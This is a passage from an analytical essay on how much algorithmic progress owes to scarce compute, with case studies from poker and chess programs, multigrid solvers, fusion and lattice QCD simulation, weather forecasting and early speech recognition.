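The regret is +1/4 for calling and -1/4 for folding, so the first player will now always call here. The values are called "counterfactual" because they assume that the first player was trying to reach this decision, so the weights leave out how often that player chooses to pass. The full algorithm also multiplies every value by the one-in-three chance of holding the queen, but this doesn't change the proportions.

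The second player now updates their strategy. Against someone who always calls with the queen or the king, the best strategy is to bet with the king and never bluff with the jack. In the next round, the first player faces a bet only when the second player holds the king, which has a weight of 1/2. Calling is worth -1 and folding -1/2. The first player's current strategy is to call, so the new regrets are zero for calling and +1/2 for folding. Adding these to the earlier totals gives 1/4 for each action, so the first player will fold half the time.

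In two-player games of this kind, each player's average strategy over all rounds approaches an equilibrium, even if the strategies themselves never settle. The upper bound on the error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

### How researchers improved it

The original algorithm works through the entire game in every round. Sampling greatly reduces the computation in each round by simulating a hand and updating only the decisions that arise in it and those that would have followed from other actions.

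CFR+, which Oskari Tammelin proposed in 2014, resets any negative total to zero, so an action that did badly at first can be played again as soon as it proves useful. In the Kuhn example, the total for folding would go from -1/4 to zero after the first round and to 1/2 after the second. The total for calling would still be 1/4, so the player would fold two-thirds of the time instead of half.

CFR+ went back to updating the whole game in every round, but Bowling and colleagues found that it needed considerably less compute than the best sampling methods. It was also easy to divide among many machines, which made a large cluster more useful.

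A later variant, Linear CFR, gives more weight to recent rounds. After 100 rounds, the first round makes up 1/5,050 of the total weight instead of 1/100, so the initial random play affects the result less. Pluribus, the program that Brown and Sandholm describe, used this variant early in its preparation. In 95% of rounds, it also skipped actions with extremely negative totals.

No-limit poker was still far too large. Researchers shrank it through abstraction, which treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes. This cut the number of decision points from 10^160 to about 10^14, but the resulting strategies had serious flaws. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that four programs based on abstraction each lost more than 3 big blinds (compulsory opening bets) per game against a method designed to find weaknesses. A player who folds every hand loses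 0.75 big blinds per game, and professionals consider a margin of 0.05 sizeable.

This approach still failed with more compute. Moravčík and colleagues also tested a strategy that distinguished every hand but still allowed only a few bet sizes. Computing it took about 14 processor-years and almost 2 TB of memory, even though players started with half the usual number of chips. The strategy lost about 2,400 per game to an opponent who bet other amounts.

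The poker program DeepStack recalculates its strategy every time it has to act. It looks ahead to the end of the betting round or, in the later rounds, to the end of the game. When it stops before the end of the game, a neural network estimates the value of each hand, given how likely each player is to hold each possible hand. Each calculation includes only a few bet sizes, which leaves about 10 million decision points that one graphics card can solve in under five seconds. The method that had found weaknesses in the older programs found none in DeepStack.

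Pluribus does not use the neural network. Where its search stops, it assumes each player can choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand. One is the strategy it computed in advance, and the others are versions of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. In rock-paper-scissors, a similar rule would let the opponent switch to paper, so playing rock every time would no longer look safe.

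### What the poker programs cost

The table separates the compute used to prepare each program from the compute it used in play. A core-hour is one processor core running for one hour. The Libratus figures come from Carnegie Mellon University, where Brown and Sandholm developed the program.

| Program | Game | Preparation | During play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus (2015) | Two players, limit | 7.9 million core-hours (900 core-years) | Uses a stored strategy |
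| DeepStack (2016) | Two players, no-limit | Over 1.5 million core-hours and half a year on one graphics processor | One graphics card |
| Libratus (2017) | Two players, no-limit | About 15 million core-hours | 1,400 cores |
| Pluribus (2019) | Six players, no-limit | 12,400 core-hours | 28 cores |

Brown and Sandholm put the cost of preparing Pluribus at about $144, using the price of spare cloud capacity at the time. At the same price per core-hour, Cepheus would have cost about $92,000 and Libratus about $174,000.

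The 1,200-fold difference between Libratus and Pluribus doesn't measure the algorithmic gain, because the programs played different games and nobody reports preparing both to the same standard. The figure may understate the gain because Pluribus played six-player poker, which is harder in some ways, or overstate it because Libratus may have used more compute than it needed to beat its opponents.

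The goal for Cepheus was a strategy so close to perfect that even an ideal opponent could not reliably show a profit in a lifetime of play, which meant losing less than one thousandth of a big blind per game, whereas Pluribus only had to beat people. Over 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals, Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per game, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. Its methods are not guaranteed to find an equilibrium in games with more than two players.

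The formula for the algorithmic share also fails here, because it was meant for fields in which both algorithmic efficiency and compute grow. If algorithms became 1,200 times more efficient while compute fell 1,200-fold, the two logarithms in the denominator would cancel, leaving a division by zero.

### Was compute scarce in poker?

Poker programs had substantial compute budgets for their time. Cepheus used roughly 10^20 operations, assuming about two billion per second per core. That is over a hundred times the compute used to train AlexNet three years earlier, and millions of times the compute allotted to a SAT solver for one competition problem. Operations on a general-purpose processor are not directly comparable with those in a neural network, but a hundredfold gap is too wide for that to matter much.

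University groups got this compute from shared supercomputers. Bowling and colleagues, most of them at the University of Alberta, ran Cepheus on 4,800 cores for 68.5 days. They say the work was only possible with resources from Compute Canada and Calcul Québec. The DeepStack team, from Alberta and two universities in Prague, solved training examples on a Quebec cluster with 6,144 cores. Brown and Sandholm had resources from the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center.

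The order of events also counts against scarcity as a simple explanation. The program that used little compute came after the ones that used a lot, when researchers already knew that CFR worked on very large games and that search could work in poker. By then Brown was also at Facebook's AI research group, so he didn't have to rely only on a university budget for compute.

Efforts to save memory are better evidence of induced innovation. Storing the regrets and strategy for Cepheus in the usual way would have taken 262 TB, but the cluster had about 6 TB of main memory and 200 TB of disk. Bowling and colleagues compressed the data about 13-fold and kept it on disk, which added only about 5% to the running time. CFR itself had succeeded largely because it needed less memory than linear programming. In both cases researchers made progress by using less of the resource that limited them, which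 was storage rather than the number of operations.

### Why search came late

Researchers put little emphasis on a shortage of compute when explaining why poker programs adopted search so late. Brown and Sandholm describe ordinary search as "fundamentally broken" in games with hidden information, for the reason shown by rock-paper-scissors. According to Moravčík and colleagues, abstraction and advance computation had dominated for almost 20 years, and nobody knew a theoretically sound way to use depth-limited search until DeepStack. Because researchers were missing this idea, the lack of a reason to save compute does not fully explain the delay.

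The first version of the idea still needed a lot of compute. DeepStack's developers had to solve 11 million randomly generated poker situations to train its main neural networks. Brown and Sandholm criticise this approach as extremely compute-intensive, and point out that it needs even more compute with additional players or hidden information. Libratus avoided the problem by searching only when it could continue to the end of the game, but that too becomes impractical with more players. Pluribus instead used four continuation strategies, which took less compute than either approach.

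This last step is the closest poker comes to supporting the scarcity hypothesis. The existing method needed a lot of compute, so researchers had a reason to look for one that needed less, and they found it. But they needed so much compute because they wanted to solve a larger game, not because compute had become harder to get. They could recognise the problem only because others had already built the version that needed more compute.

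### Modern chess engines on old machines

In chess, researchers had the basic search methods by the 1950s, so they could use faster machines to search deeper. Chess programs have Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead over an opponent implies scoring about 64% of the available points. In *Historic trends in chess AI*, AI Impacts finds that the rating of the best program on a Swedish list rose roughly linearly. The one notable jump, in 2008, equalled about four years of progress and occurred partly because the contest used new hardware.

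*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) estimated how well Stockfish 8, a leading chess engine from 2016, would have played on older computers by limiting the number of positions it could examine. On a simulated 1994 home computer, it reached the level of Garry Kasparov, then world champion. To beat Kasparov in 1997, IBM needed Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips.

A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), revised the date to 1997, still about ten years before contemporary programs on home computers reached that level. It also shows how much additional compute helped at different compute budgets. The table groups its results by 16-fold reductions in compute.

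| Positions examined per move | Rating | Average loss per halving of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 24 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 101 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 225 |

Extra compute therefore added far more points on a slow machine than on a fast one. An algorithmic improvement that added 200 points would match about one doubling of compute at the bottom of the table and about eight at the top. If algorithms added the same number of points at every compute budget, they would account for a larger share of progress at large budgets, as with SAT solvers.

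Better algorithms may not add the same number of rating points on all hardware. A 2020 experiment found that Stockfish's lead over older programs shrank on the slowest machines, where no program can do much computation. The effect of hardware is clearer for neural-network engines. They can beat conventional engines on modern hardware, but Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on a machine from the 1990s. Some old machines could not run such a network at all.

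The historical dates are uncertain. The follow-up gives a speed of 6,200 positions per second for a 1995 Pentium. At 22.5 seconds per move, the pace used to set the baseline, that speed would give a rating above 2950, higher than Kasparov's 2860. A contributor to the forum thread *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* estimates 2900 to 2950 for the later Stockfish 11 on the same kind of machine. The simulations also gave the engine more memory than many old computers had, although a version rewritten for those computers might have run several times faster.

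### Old chess engines on modern machines

The reverse experiment is harder because an old engine may lose too badly for its games to be informative. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 games against a current Stockfish on a modern machine. The result shows that algorithms improved greatly, but it can't be used to estimate how much compute Rebel would have needed to catch up.

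The chess program Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. Over the same period, processors costing less than $1,000 became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. Algorithms therefore contributed five doublings and hardware three, which makes the algorithmic share about 63%.

The share of progress due to algorithms is less certain when measured in Elo points. Eight times the compute raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. That is half of the 379-point gap between the versions on a list that tests many engines, but 30% of the 631-point gap when Stockfish's developers test versions against each other. Algorithms therefore account for 50 to 70% of the improvement. In statistical estimates over a longer period, computing power accounts for a somewhat larger share.

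The experiment used only games of 30 seconds or less, so the result may not hold at tournament speed. It also leaves out the compute used to train the small neural network in Stockfish 13. But some of the eightfold hardware gain came from additional cores, and extra cores help chess programs less than faster cores do. *The New Chess World Champion* puts the benefit of each doubling of cores at only about 60–65%. Counting hardware by its effect on play would therefore raise the algorithms' share.

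These results partly reflect how much compute developers use to test their work. Important chess competitions use games lasting from several minutes to more than an hour, but developers usually test changes to Stockfish in games of about 30 seconds because they need thousands of games to detect a small improvement. They are therefore more likely to miss an idea that helps only in long games. The compute available for research can limit which algorithms developers keep, even when the final program will run on a fast machine.

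### Which game fits the scarcity hypothesis better?

Poker fits the predicted pattern better, because new algorithms brought improvements that more compute could not have brought with the old ones. But this was mainly because poker programs had lacked a sound search method. As with recent SAT solvers, low returns to compute explain the algorithms' large role better than scarce compute does.

Chess gives the hypothesis less support. Researchers could use extra compute from the start, and hardware kept improving, but algorithms still contributed about half or more of the recent gains. Over the eight years between the two versions of Stockfish, the algorithmic gain was about 54% a year and the hardware gain about 30%. Vision algorithms improved faster than chess algorithms, even though compute for vision also grew faster, so the comparison gives no sign that slow growth in compute speeds up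 algorithmic progress.

Poker may become more like chess now that its programs can search. Brown and Sandholm expected more compute and memory to make Pluribus stronger, but sized it to play on a machine with 128 GB of memory. Researchers are also moving CFR to graphics processors, and *GPU-CFR* (2026) claims an 80-fold speed-up. As with linear-programming solvers, faster growth in usable compute could reduce the algorithms' share of the progress.

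## Why did scientific computing gain so much from algorithms when it had supercomputers?

In several fields that use the largest computers, researchers report algorithmic gains as large as the hardware gains. We would not expect this if algorithms mattered mainly where compute budgets were small. Compute in these fields also grew quickly. The winning speed for the Gordon Bell Prize, which rewards fast scientific programs on large computers, rose from a billion operations a second in 1988 to 207 trillion in 2006, nearly doubling every year (Keyes 2007).

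### The Poisson equation

The standard example is the Poisson equation, which gives the electric potential around a set of charges. Similar equations appear in models of gravity and fluid flow. To solve it on a computer, a programmer divides a cube into n × n × n cells. Each cell gets one equation linking its value to those of its six neighbours, so there are n³ equations to solve together, or 262,144 when n = 64.

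Banded elimination works the way students solve simultaneous equations, by using each equation to remove one unknown from the others. If the program numbers the cells layer by layer, neighbours in adjacent layers are n² places apart. Removing one unknown then means updating a block of about n² by n² numbers, which takes about n⁴ operations, and removing all n³ unknowns takes about n⁷. Full multigrid, a method that uses grids of several sizes, needs a fixed number of operations per cell, or about n³ in total. The algorithmic gain is therefore

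n⁷ / n³ = n⁴

which is about 65,000 at n = 16 and 16.8 million at n = 64.

Keyes (2008), in *Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing*, lists four landmarks in this progress. The gains in the table follow from his operation counts, with base-2 logarithms and no constant factors.

| Year | Method | Operations | Gain at n = 16 | Gain at n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Banded elimination | n⁷ | 1 | 1 |
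| 1950 | Successive over-relaxation | n⁴ log n | 1,000 | 44,000 |
| 1971 | Conjugate gradients | n^3.5 log n | 4,100 | 350,000 |
| 1984 | Full multigrid | n³ | 65,000 | 16.8 million |

At n = 64, a calculation that would have taken six months takes one second. Keyes points out that computers doubled in speed about 24 times over the same 36 years or so, which multiplies their speed by 16.8 million, the same factor as the gain from algorithms. The algorithmic share is therefore 50%. The U.S. Department of Energy's *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* (2003), which Keyes edited, makes the same comparison.

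The exact match depends on choosing n = 64. With the same 24 doublings of hardware, the algorithmic share would be 40% at n = 16 and 57% at n = 256.

The algorithmic share also depends on the starting point. Banded elimination has to store about n⁵ numbers, or a billion at n = 64, far more than any computer of 1947 could hold. For large grids, scientists already had a better method, Gauss-Seidel iteration, which dates from the nineteenth century and takes about n⁵ log n operations. With Gauss-Seidel as the starting point, the gain at n = 64 is about 25,000-fold and the algorithmic share is 38%.

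Algorithms also did not improve as steadily as hardware. On a log scale, nearly two thirds of the gain over elimination came by 1950, when computers had very little power. This timing fits the scarcity hypothesis better than the overall comparison does, although new fields also tend to make their easiest discoveries early.

### How multigrid works

A simple way to solve the equations is to start with a guess and sweep through the grid, adjusting each cell to fit its neighbours. A few sweeps remove most of the error that changes sharply from one cell to the next. But an error that varies slowly across the grid hardly shrinks, because each cell already nearly agrees with the cells around it. Multigrid removes the slowly varying error on coarser grids:

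1. Sweep through the fine grid a few times to remove the sharp errors.
2. Calculate how far each equation is from balancing, and pass these amounts to a grid with half as many cells in each direction.
3. Sweep through the coarser grid to estimate the remaining error. An error that stretched over 32 fine cells now stretches over 16, so the sweeps remove it faster.
4. Move to coarser and coarser grids until so few cells remain that solving the equations is easy.
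5. Carry the corrections back to the finer grids, filling in the values between cells, and sweep again on each grid.

The coarse grids add little work. Each has an eighth as many cells as the next finer one, so all the grids together take 1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + ..., or about 1.14 times as much work as the finest grid alone. Full multigrid begins on the coarsest grid and uses each solution as the first guess for the next finer grid, so it needs only a few cycles on each.

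According to the U.S. Department of Energy's report, all the improvements in the Poisson example exploit the mathematical fact that separate regions influence each other very smoothly. A program can therefore represent the effect of a distant region with few numbers. As with SAT solvers, the problem's structure made a large saving possible regardless of budget.

### Larger machines make multigrid worth more

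Suppose a machine can solve the equations by elimination up to n = 64. A machine 16.8 million times faster could reach only about n = 690, an 11-fold increase, because the work grows as n⁷. Starting from n = 64 with multigrid, the same speedup would allow n = 16,384, a 256-fold increase, provided there was enough memory.

The earlier formula for scale-dependent gains gives the same result. With the usual way of turning the equation into a grid, the error in the solution falls as 1/n². Elimination uses about n⁷ operations, so its error falls as C^(-2/7), where C is compute, while multigrid's error falls as C^(-2/3). The ratio of the exponents is 7/3, so each tenfold rise in the compute given to multigrid multiplies its advantage by 10^(4/3), or about 22. With the ratio of 1.4 that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for language models, the advantage would grow only 2.5-fold.

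Constant factors matter most at small scale. If multigrid took 50n³ operations and elimination took n⁷, the gain would be only about fivefold at n = 4 but about 340,000-fold at n = 64. A researcher with a tiny grid would have little reason to write a complicated multigrid program.

Multigrid thus complements compute in the economists' sense, and Acemoglu's theory implies that scarce compute discourages such inventions. The owners of the largest machines had the most to gain from multigrid. Later algorithms could not improve how the work scales with grid size, because any program that fills an n × n × n grid has to calculate n³ values. They could only lower the constant factor or avoid filling the whole grid.

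### "Effective speed" in fusion and combustion

The Poisson equation is a simple problem, but a full simulation combines many calculations. In the early 2000s, researchers funded by the U.S. Department of Energy tried to measure progress in whole simulations. *Plasma Science Contribution to the SCaLeS Report* (Jardin, 2003) charts "effective speed" in fusion research, where physicists simulate hot, electrically charged gas inside magnetic fields. Like effective compute, effective speed combines hardware and algorithmic gains.

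Jardin presents the chart with a short caption and a general remark about 30 years of progress. He does not explain there how he chose the points, which programs they represent, or whether old and new programs reached the same accuracy. The chart therefore shows that fusion researchers considered algorithms very important, but it can't be used to reliably estimate how much of the progress came from algorithms.

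A plan that Keyes presented in 2008 is easier to check. It describes how to go from simulating a small fusion device to simulating ITER, the large international reactor, which would take 10¹² times as much compute with the simplest method. Keyes and Jardin hoped to make up that whole factor within ten years.

| Source of improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| Faster and more efficient processors | 30 |
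| More processors working at once | 30 |
| More accurate formulas, which need fewer cells | 10 |
| Grids that follow the magnetic field | 10 |
| Adaptive grids, with small cells only where needed | 10,000 |
| Methods that allow longer time steps | 1,000 |

The four algorithmic factors multiply to 10⁹, a share of 75%. This is a forecast, measured against a uniform grid with very short time steps, which nobody would have used for ITER. The factor for adaptive grids assumes that less than 1% of the reactor's volume needs small cells and that the rest needs about 100 times less detail.

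Changes to programs that physicists already used brought smaller gains. Keyes reports that a new equation solver made two-dimensional tests of NIMROD, a fusion program, 100 times faster, but its three-dimensional production runs only about five times faster. In M3D, another fusion program, replacing an older solver with multigrid also gave a fivefold speed-up. Each change improved only one part of a program, so these figures don't contradict the plan, but they suggest that the gain over a naive method can be far larger than the gain over the method a field was using.

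Combustion researchers used similar measures. APDEC's *Combustion Applications* describes a flame simulation with an "effective resolution" of 256 × 256 × 512 cells, or about 34 million. The program's adaptive grid had small cells only around the flame, and the effective resolution is the number of cells it would have needed if they were small everywhere. Keyes credits adaptive grids with a 10,000-fold speed-up in a flame simulation that ran on 2,048 processors. That speed-up applies to someone who would otherwise have run the same simulation on a uniform grid, but a researcher without adaptive grids would more likely have simulated a smaller flame.

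The same research group also removed sound waves from its equations. Sound crosses a cell much faster than the slowly moving gas does, so a conventional program has to take time steps short enough to follow the sound. If sound travels 100 times faster than the gas, a program that ignores it can take steps roughly 100 times longer. According to Berkeley Lab, such algorithms and parallel machines together raised the number of variables in the group's simulations from hundreds of thousands to over a billion in five years. That figure doesn't separate the contribution of the algorithms from that of the machines.

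These comparisons were also used to argue for funding. The 2003 report called for major new investment in both computers and algorithm research, and *Building a Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* (Keyes, 2003) describes asking scientists what they would do with a hundred or a thousand times as much computing power. A chart that shows hardware and algorithms contributing equally helps the case for funding both. Anyone can verify the operation counts for the Poisson equation, but the effective-speed figures need more caution.

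### The cost wall in lattice quantum chromodynamics

Lattice quantum chromodynamics offers better evidence, because physicists published estimates of how much computation it required before and after a set of new algorithms appeared. Quantum chromodynamics is the theory of the force that binds quarks into protons and neutrons. To calculate its predictions, physicists replace space and time with a four-dimensional grid, the lattice, and use random sampling to generate many configurations, which are possible states of the fields on the grid.

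According to Giusti's *Light dynamical fermions on the lattice* (2006), a lack of computing power confined most of this work for more than twenty years to an approximation that left out the effects of pairs of quarks and antiquarks that briefly appear and vanish. Physicists began large simulations with these effects in the late 1990s, but had to give the lightest quarks unrealistically high masses. Lighter quarks make the equations harder to solve, so the program needs more steps for each configuration.

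At a conference in Berlin in 2001, physicists compared estimates of how much computation realistic simulations would need. *Recent Progress in Lattice QCD* (2009) reports that, by one formula from that time, 1,000 configurations on a typical lattice would take 25 teraflops-years if the pion, a light particle made of a quark and an antiquark, had about twice its real mass, and more than 600 at its real mass. A teraflops-year is a trillion operations a second for a year, or about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. The realistic simulation would have needed about 2 × 10²² operations, roughly as many as training BiT-L, one of the largest image-recognition networks of 2020. Physicists called this steep rise in computation the Berlin Wall.

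The main algorithm at the time was hybrid Monte Carlo. It treats the fields like a moving physical system, repeatedly calculating the forces on them and moving them a short step. After a series of steps, it accepts or rejects the new configuration so that the sample follows the theory. Calculating the force from the quarks takes a lot of computation because each calculation requires solving a very large set of equations.

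The new algorithms split this force into a strong part that took little computation and a weak part that took much more. A weak force changes the fields slowly, so the program could recalculate it less often without losing much accuracy. If the weak part was ten times weaker than the strong one, for example, the program could use steps about ten times longer for it and solve the difficult equations a tenth as often. *Algorithms for Dynamical Fermions* describes a version that chose each step length so that force times step length stayed roughly constant.

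Giusti compares the cost formulas from before and after this change. In the old formula, cost rose as the cube of 1/m, where m is the quark mass, and as the seventh power of 1/a, where a is the distance between lattice points. In the new formula, the powers were one and six, and the starting cost was about 100 times lower. The algorithmic gain is therefore about

100 × (20 MeV / m)² × (0.1 fm / a)

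MeV is a unit of mass used in particle physics, and a femtometre (fm) is a millionth of a billionth of a metre. The table shows the computation, in teraflops-years, needed for 100 configurations on a lattice 3 fm wide.

| Quark mass | Lattice spacing | Old cost | New cost | Algorithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 MeV | 0.1 fm | 0.4 | 0.015 | 25 |
| 20 MeV | 0.1 fm | 3 | 0.03 | 100 |
| 10 MeV | 0.1 fm | 24 | 0.06 | 400 |
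| 10 MeV | 0.05 fm | 3,100 | 3.8 | 800 |

Giusti calls the new formula crude, and the rows for 10 MeV apply it to lighter quarks than those in the simulations it was based on. *Recent Progress in Lattice QCD* gives a smaller overall gain, 20- to 30-fold. Still, later work supports the claim that the new algorithms helped most with light quarks. *Lattice QCD* (2008) reports that the computation needed hardly depended on quark mass until the mass fell below 5 MeV, and *The Rational Hybrid Monte Carlo Algorithm* reports that it depended on mass much less than before for several ways of representing quarks.

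The fastest Gordon Bell Prize programs became about 18 times faster between 2001 and 2006. If that speedup roughly measures compute growth, a 20- to 30-fold algorithmic gain accounts for 51% to 54% of total progress, and a 100-fold gain accounts for 61%. The prize-winning programs solved different problems on different machines, so these shares could easily be off by ten percentage points or more. Even so, algorithms contributed about as much as compute in a field with very large budgets.

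### Did the cost wall lead to the new algorithms?

The timing fits induced innovation. Before the Berlin conference, the chairman of a discussion panel asked research groups to estimate how much computing future simulations would need. *Cost of QCD simulations with n_f=2 dynamical Wilson fermions*, one of the responses, says such estimates were needed to choose the best algorithms for the next generation of machines. Two years later, *Actions for dynamical fermion simulations* warned that the simulations would probably become even more difficult than the formula for computing requirements implied, and urged more work on algorithms. Within about three years, researchers had greatly reduced the part of the computing requirements that worried them most.

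The availability of substitutes for compute also fits this explanation. Physicists could already simulate light quarks with much less compute by using staggered fermions, another way of representing quarks on the lattice. But this method relied on a mathematical shortcut that some of them did not trust, because nobody had shown that it led to a properly defined theory. Those who rejected the shortcut had no easy substitute for compute, so they had a particularly strong reason to look for better algorithms.

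Other facts fit this explanation less well. Compute had been even scarcer in the previous two decades, when physicists mostly settled for the approximation. They ran into the limits of their compute only after machines had become fast enough for full simulations, much as poker researchers learned how much compute DeepStack's method needed by building it. Using different step lengths for different forces, an important part of the solution, also dates from 1992. Existing knowledge probably helped as much as the incentive to save compute, as in Popp's study of energy patents.

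Lattice quantum chromodynamics is nevertheless one of the better examples of inducement in computing. Researchers identified an operation that took a lot of compute, predicted that it would block their work, and then found ways to do it less often. Compute was scarce because the calculation they wanted to do was so large, even though the price of an operation was falling throughout.

### Weather forecasts and oil wells

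*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, a study of weather forecasting and oil exploration by Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso, reaches a different conclusion about compute-rich fields. It fits a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power and uses R², which measures how closely the points follow the line, as the share of the variation in performance that computing power explains.

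The average error in the American government weather agency's three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 degrees in 2017. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a drop of about a third of a degree, and computing power explained 94% of the variation. For seven-day forecasts, it explained 73%.

More compute helps weather forecasters. Forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the blocks' length, width and height takes about eight times as much compute. The main European forecasting centre reduced the width from 210 km in 1979 to 9 km in 2016. Forecasters also run a program many times with slightly different starting conditions, which can multiply the compute by 50 to 100.

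But R² cannot separate the effect of compute from that of anything else that improved at the same time. Suppose computing power rises tenfold every six years and the forecast error falls by a third of a degree over each six-year period. The points lie on a straight line, so computing power "explains" 100% of the improvement. It would still "explain" 100% if better algorithms and satellites had caused nine tenths of the improvement, as long as they also improved steadily. Thompson, Ge and Manso acknowledge part of this problem when they write that their figures for computing power implicitly include the algorithm changes needed to use it.

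They argue that compute is nevertheless the cause, because scientists test whether more of it improves their results before they pay for larger machines. For example, the weather agency can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours and see whether the forecast improves. Such tests show that compute helps, but researchers could measure its share of the progress only if they also ran old forecasting programs on new machines.

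Researchers have done this for chess, and the results suggest that the regression overstates the role of compute. Thompson, Ge and Manso attribute 88% of the variation in chess ratings to computing power, which leaves 12% for algorithms and everything else. Direct tests of Stockfish versions put the algorithmic share at 50% to 70%, though over a much shorter period. In Go, computing power explained only 49% of the variation, and a new search method had brought a sudden improvement in 2006. The regression seems to detect algorithmic progress mainly when it is sudden.

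The oil result is weaker still. Each of the large oil companies in the study had a more powerful supercomputer than the American weather agency, and used it to map underground rock from reflected sound waves. Thompson, Ge and Manso planned to study four companies but kept only BP, because two had too little data and a third had success rates that jumped implausibly between 0 and 100%. From 33 observations of BP's exploratory offshore drilling, they estimated that a tenfold rise in computing power raised the success rate by 43 percentage points.

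BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. By that estimate, this growth would have added 228 percentage points to a rate that cannot exceed 100%. The estimate is possible only because Thompson, Ge and Manso also assume that drilling became harder by 14 points a year as companies used up the easier sites. They removed this time trend before calculating that computing power explained 85% of the remaining variation. Removing the trend would also have removed any steady improvement in algorithms, so the 85% is weak evidence about the algorithmic share.

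Oil exploration shows that some methods are impractical until there is enough compute. In the late 1970s, geophysicists knew the equations for building a three-dimensional picture of the rock, but solving them took too much computing power. They began solving them in the early 1980s, once machines were cheaper and faster. Exploratory wells succeed about 70% of the time with three-dimensional pictures and 30% to 35% without them. Splitting the credit for that improvement between the method and the machines makes little sense, because it required both.

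### Can compute be both abundant and scarce?

A defender of the scarcity hypothesis could reply, with good evidence, that these fields had a great deal of compute but still too little for their problems. Keyes notes that fusion researchers used 32% of the computing time at one of the U.S. Department of Energy's main centres in 2003, and Jardin estimated that they needed 100 to 10,000 times more effective speed to model planned reactors completely. According to the department's report, a typical calculation of one property of a proton or neutron took over a year on all the computers available to theorists.

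The claim that compute was scarce despite supercomputers can't be tested if compute counts as scarce whenever researchers want more of it. Almost any scientist can name a calculation too large for today's machines. Weather forecasters would like to divide the atmosphere into blocks 1 km wide, which would take about 2,000 times as much compute, yet compute is supposed to account for most of the progress in their field. If researchers in both weather forecasting and lattice quantum chromodynamics want more compute than they have, that shortage can't explain why algorithms account for a larger share of the progress in one field than in the other. Inferring that compute must have been scarce because researchers found better algorithms would be circular.

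One way to test the claim is to choose a standard problem in each field and divide the compute it needs by the compute a typical group has. For a group with one teraflops-year in 2001, the ratio for a realistic lattice simulation was over 600. If the claim is right, algorithms should improve faster over the following years in fields with higher ratios, and more slowly once the ratio has fallen. But a high ratio may simply mean that a field's algorithms are poor and easy to improve, in which case they would tend to improve faster even if scarcity didn't motivate anyone to work on them.

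The way computing centres allocate time would provide a better measure. Researchers could record the fraction of each field's requests that centres refused, or how much other funding its groups would give up for another hour on the machine, and then track algorithmic gains over the next decade. The reply would be wrong if heavily rationed fields improved no faster than others with similar numbers of researchers and similarly inefficient algorithms.

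## Why did speech recognition have to wait for more compute?

If scarce compute reliably led to large algorithmic gains, speech recognition should have had them early, because for decades its researchers' machines were too slow for their ideas. In 1971 some of these researchers included a limit on compute in their goals, and within five years they had found a way to skip most of the computation. But the neural networks that later made recognition much more accurate took a great deal of compute to train, and they replaced the standard method only after about 2010.

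### The 1971 goals

In 1971 a study group under the computer scientist Allen Newell proposed a five-year research programme, which the American defence research agency DARPA later funded. The group wanted a program that could understand speech without pauses between words, from many speakers and with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. It should misunderstand less than 10% of what people said and use about 300 million instructions for each second of speech. *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* describes the programs that Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon University built.

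| Program | Test | Errors | Instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay-I (1972) | a range of tasks | 69% of sentences | 3–15 million |
| Dragon (1974) | a range of tasks | 51% of sentences | 14–50 million |
| Harpy (1976) | 1,011 words | 5% misunderstood | about a tenth of the 300 million allowed |
| Hearsay-II (1976) | the same 1,011 words | 16% misunderstood | 2–20 times as many as Harpy |

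Dragon got more sentences right than Hearsay-I, but took five to ten times as long. Harpy met all the goals on a PDP-10, a large shared computer of the period, and got only 3% of words wrong. Its test was easy by later standards, because people asked for documents in sentences that followed a fixed grammar, and Harpy had templates of each speaker's sounds. On strings of spoken digits, using the same templates for everyone raised the error rate from 2% to 7%.

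Harpy and Hearsay-II came from the same laboratory and handled the same vocabulary and grammar, so comparing them gives a fair idea of how much a better search helped. Harpy made fewer mistakes with 2 to 20 times less compute.

### How Dragon and Harpy searched

James Baker's Dragon represented every permitted sentence as a path through a network of states, where each state stood for part of a sound in a word. The program measured the speech every hundredth of a second and looked for the path that best matched the measurements. If there were 100 states and any state could follow any other, one second of speech would have 100^100 possible paths.

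Dragon avoided listing them by using a hidden Markov model. The states are hidden because the program receives only the sounds and has to infer the states from them. The model assumes that what comes next depends only on the current state, so the program needs to store only the best path to each state at each moment. In the example, it compares 100 ways of reaching each of 100 states, and does this 100 times, for a total of a million comparisons.

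Harpy kept Dragon's network, dropped its probabilities of moving from one state to another, and added beam search. After each step, it discarded every path that matched the speech much worse than the best one. Suppose someone says "recognize speech". At first "wreck a nice beach" may match almost as well, so the program keeps both. Once one falls far enough behind, the program stops extending it. If only five of the 100 states survive at a typical step, the work falls about 20-fold. However, the program may discard the correct sentence if the speaker mumbles the first word.

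Harpy also did some of its work in advance. The pronunciation of a word changes slightly depending on the words around it. According to *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), the thesis that introduced the program, Harpy applied the rules for these changes once, while building the network, so it didn't have to apply them again for every sentence.

Memory was scarce too. Reddy thought Harpy's network would be hard to extend to vocabularies of more than 10,000 words, so his team began work on Locust, a version that kept the network in secondary storage and loaded parts of it when needed. Locust ran on a PDP-11, a smaller machine than Harpy's PDP-10, and was about as fast and accurate as Harpy. Decades later, poker researchers did something similar when they compressed their strategy and kept it on disk.

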